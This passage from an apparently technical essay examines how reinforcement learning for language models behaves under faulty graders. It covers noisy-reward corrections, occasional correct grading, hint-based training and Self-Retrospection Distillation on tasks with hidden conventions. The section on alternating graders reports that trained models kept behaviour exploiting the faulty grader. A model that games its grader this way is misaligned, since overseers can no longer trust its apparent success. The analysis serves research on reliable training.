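Combining the forward correction with appeals, which also supplied the estimate of ρ₁, raised the scores of the four models in the earlier table to 33.7, 53.2, 17.3 and 43.1, higher than any other method there. The forward correction also tolerated errors in the estimated rate, whereas the backward correction became less reliable when Cai and colleagues overestimated the rates, because its denominator shrank.

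But neither correction removes the preference for a hidden convention. In the running example, matching would still get 2.4 times the push of solving. By Davis and Recht's argument, the weights for a pass and a failure matter only through their difference. In the forward correction, that difference is ρ₁ − (ρ₁ − 1) = 1, whatever rate the trainer enters. In the backward correction, it is 1/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), which changes the size of the update but not its direction. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The gains in the experiments may come from better-sized updates or from dropping the normalization.

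Cai and colleagues assume in their proofs that, among correct answers, the grader's verdict does not depend on the text. A hidden convention breaks this assumption completely. They acknowledge that a bias remains when the assumption fails, and they recommend combining the correction with a better grader or a model of how errors vary.

Estimating the rate separately for each task could make the problem worse. A match rate of 5% means ρ₁ = 0.95, so the backward correction would multiply that task's rewards by 20. The tasks with the rarest required strings would produce the largest updates. This might help the model learn a shared convention faster, but for one-off conventions it would mostly amplify accidental matches.

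If no rollout matches, neither correction can help. The backward correction gives every rollout the same value, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* that no rescaling can turn equal rewards into a signal. The forward correction does produce a non-zero update, because it doesn't subtract the mean. With ρ₁ = 0.2, every rollout gets −0.8, whether or not it solved the task. These equal penalties cancel on average over many samples, so they add noise without distinguishing correct rollouts from incorrect ones.

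### Using a correct grader some of the time

A trainer may have a reliable grader that is too expensive to use at every step, such as a panel of engineers or a very strong model. To test whether occasional use would be enough, Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty grader and the correct one on their arithmetic task.

How much the correct grader helped depended on how much harm the faulty one did. When the faulty grader alone made accuracy plateau, using the correct grader once every ten steps made the effect closer to a delay. When the faulty grader alone caused a collapse, using the correct one once every ten steps only slowed the collapse, but using it every other step prevented it.

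In most cases the models kept the behaviour that exploited the faulty grader and combined it with correct reasoning. Nearly every rollout then passed the faulty grader, so the groups it scored provided no training signal. The models therefore learned arithmetic almost entirely from the steps with the correct grader.

These runs all concerned graders that accept wrong answers. The two-factor model suggests a similar outcome for hidden conventions. In the running example, a grader that ignores the convention gives, on average, about eleven times as much push toward solving the task as one that enforces it. Using it in one step out of ten would roughly double the total push. It would not teach the model to drop the convention, because it accepts solutions with or without the required name, and the other nine steps still favour that name. If no rollout ever uses the required name, the grader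 that ignores the convention would supply all the learning on that task.

Egashira and colleagues had a correct grader because a computer can check decimal addition. For the archiving task, someone would first have to find the four hidden strings and write a test that accepts alternatives. That test could then replace the old one in every step. Alternating between graders makes more sense when an accurate verdict requires an expensive review of each rollout.

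### Learning from groups in which every rollout fails

Some methods extract a signal from failed groups by giving the model information beyond the reward. For each hard problem, *POPE* (2026) uses as a hint a short opening section of a reference solution that lets the untrained model succeed at least once. The prompt includes this section, and the model continues from there. Training mixes problems with and without hints in equal numbers, and the model is never trained to reproduce the reference text. Models trained this way gradually learned to solve, without hints, problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to teach them.

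A hint works if it supplies an idea that the model can later find without it. On a task with a hidden convention, the hint would probably supply the convention. SETA's reference script for the archiving task creates counters called `archived_successfully` and `skipped_oversized` before it makes any archives, then adds `.zip` to each name and sets each status to `ok`. A model that can already write the script doesn't need help with the archiving, so the shortest useful hint would reveal these strings. Training would then reward copying them. Without the hint, the model could pass only by remembering strings that are useless in other tasks. This is an inference from how *POPE* chooses its hints, since there appear to be no published runs of it on such tasks.

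The same effect could serve as a diagnostic. If showing the model only the names from the reference solution raises the pass rate from zero to 60%, the names were the obstacle. A trainer could run this check on any task that every rollout fails, then add the names to the task text.

Self-Retrospection Distillation uses the failed rollouts. Before training on a task, the model predicts which mistakes an attempt is likely to make, using only the task and its environment. A frozen copy of the model then evaluates that prediction word by word, with access to the finished rollouts and the correct answer. An extra training term moves the model's word probabilities toward the copy's. This term does not require rewards to differ within a group, so the model can learn from any group.

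Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the extra term on coding problems with four sizes of Qwen3.5 and dynamic sampling switched off. For the 2-billion-parameter model, all rollouts failed in 98% of groups. Ordinary group-relative training never got above 1.6% success and ended at 0.0%, while training with the extra term reached 60.6%. Adding the term to GRPO also improved the 4-billion-parameter model's results in mathematics, coding and search by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. The large difference for the 2-billion-parameter model suggests that many of its failures had a simple common cause, perhaps in how it used its tools or presented its answers, though the success rates alone can't confirm this.

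The method assumes that a failed rollout contains a mistake. The prompt that produces the lessons says the attempt "is WRONG" and includes the correct answer. It instructs the model to list one to three specific errors, each with a general rule that would have prevented it. Separate notes cover attempts that ran out of space or produced no readable answer. For any other failure, the note instructs the model to identify a conceptual or computational mistake. The prompt has no option for reporting that the attempt was correct and the grader was too strict.

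On the archiving task, such a prompt could produce a false lesson in two ways. The model can see the reference solution, so it might notice the different field names and, because the instructions ask for a rule that applies to other problems, conclude that status fields should always use `ok`. Or it might look for a deeper mistake and invent one in a script that archived everything correctly. The next step merges the lessons from all failed rollouts of the task and drops those that occur only once. This normally removes noise, but rollouts that fail for the same hidden reason are likely to produce the same false lesson, which would survive the merge.

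This too is an inference, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not train on tasks selected for hidden conventions. False lessons might have little effect, because the extra term has a small weight and trains predictions about mistakes rather than the solutions directly. Learning an unstated rule would also do no harm where the rule is real and recurs, such as the input format a tool requires. For one-off conventions, though, a method that learns from failure can be worse than a zero-advantage group, which at least leaves correct habits unchanged.

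The order of the repairs therefore matters, because SETA's judge examines tasks that every rollout fails, which are also the tasks where hints and retrospection have the most influence. Running the judge before them would remove many cases where a failed rollout has no mistake to learn from.
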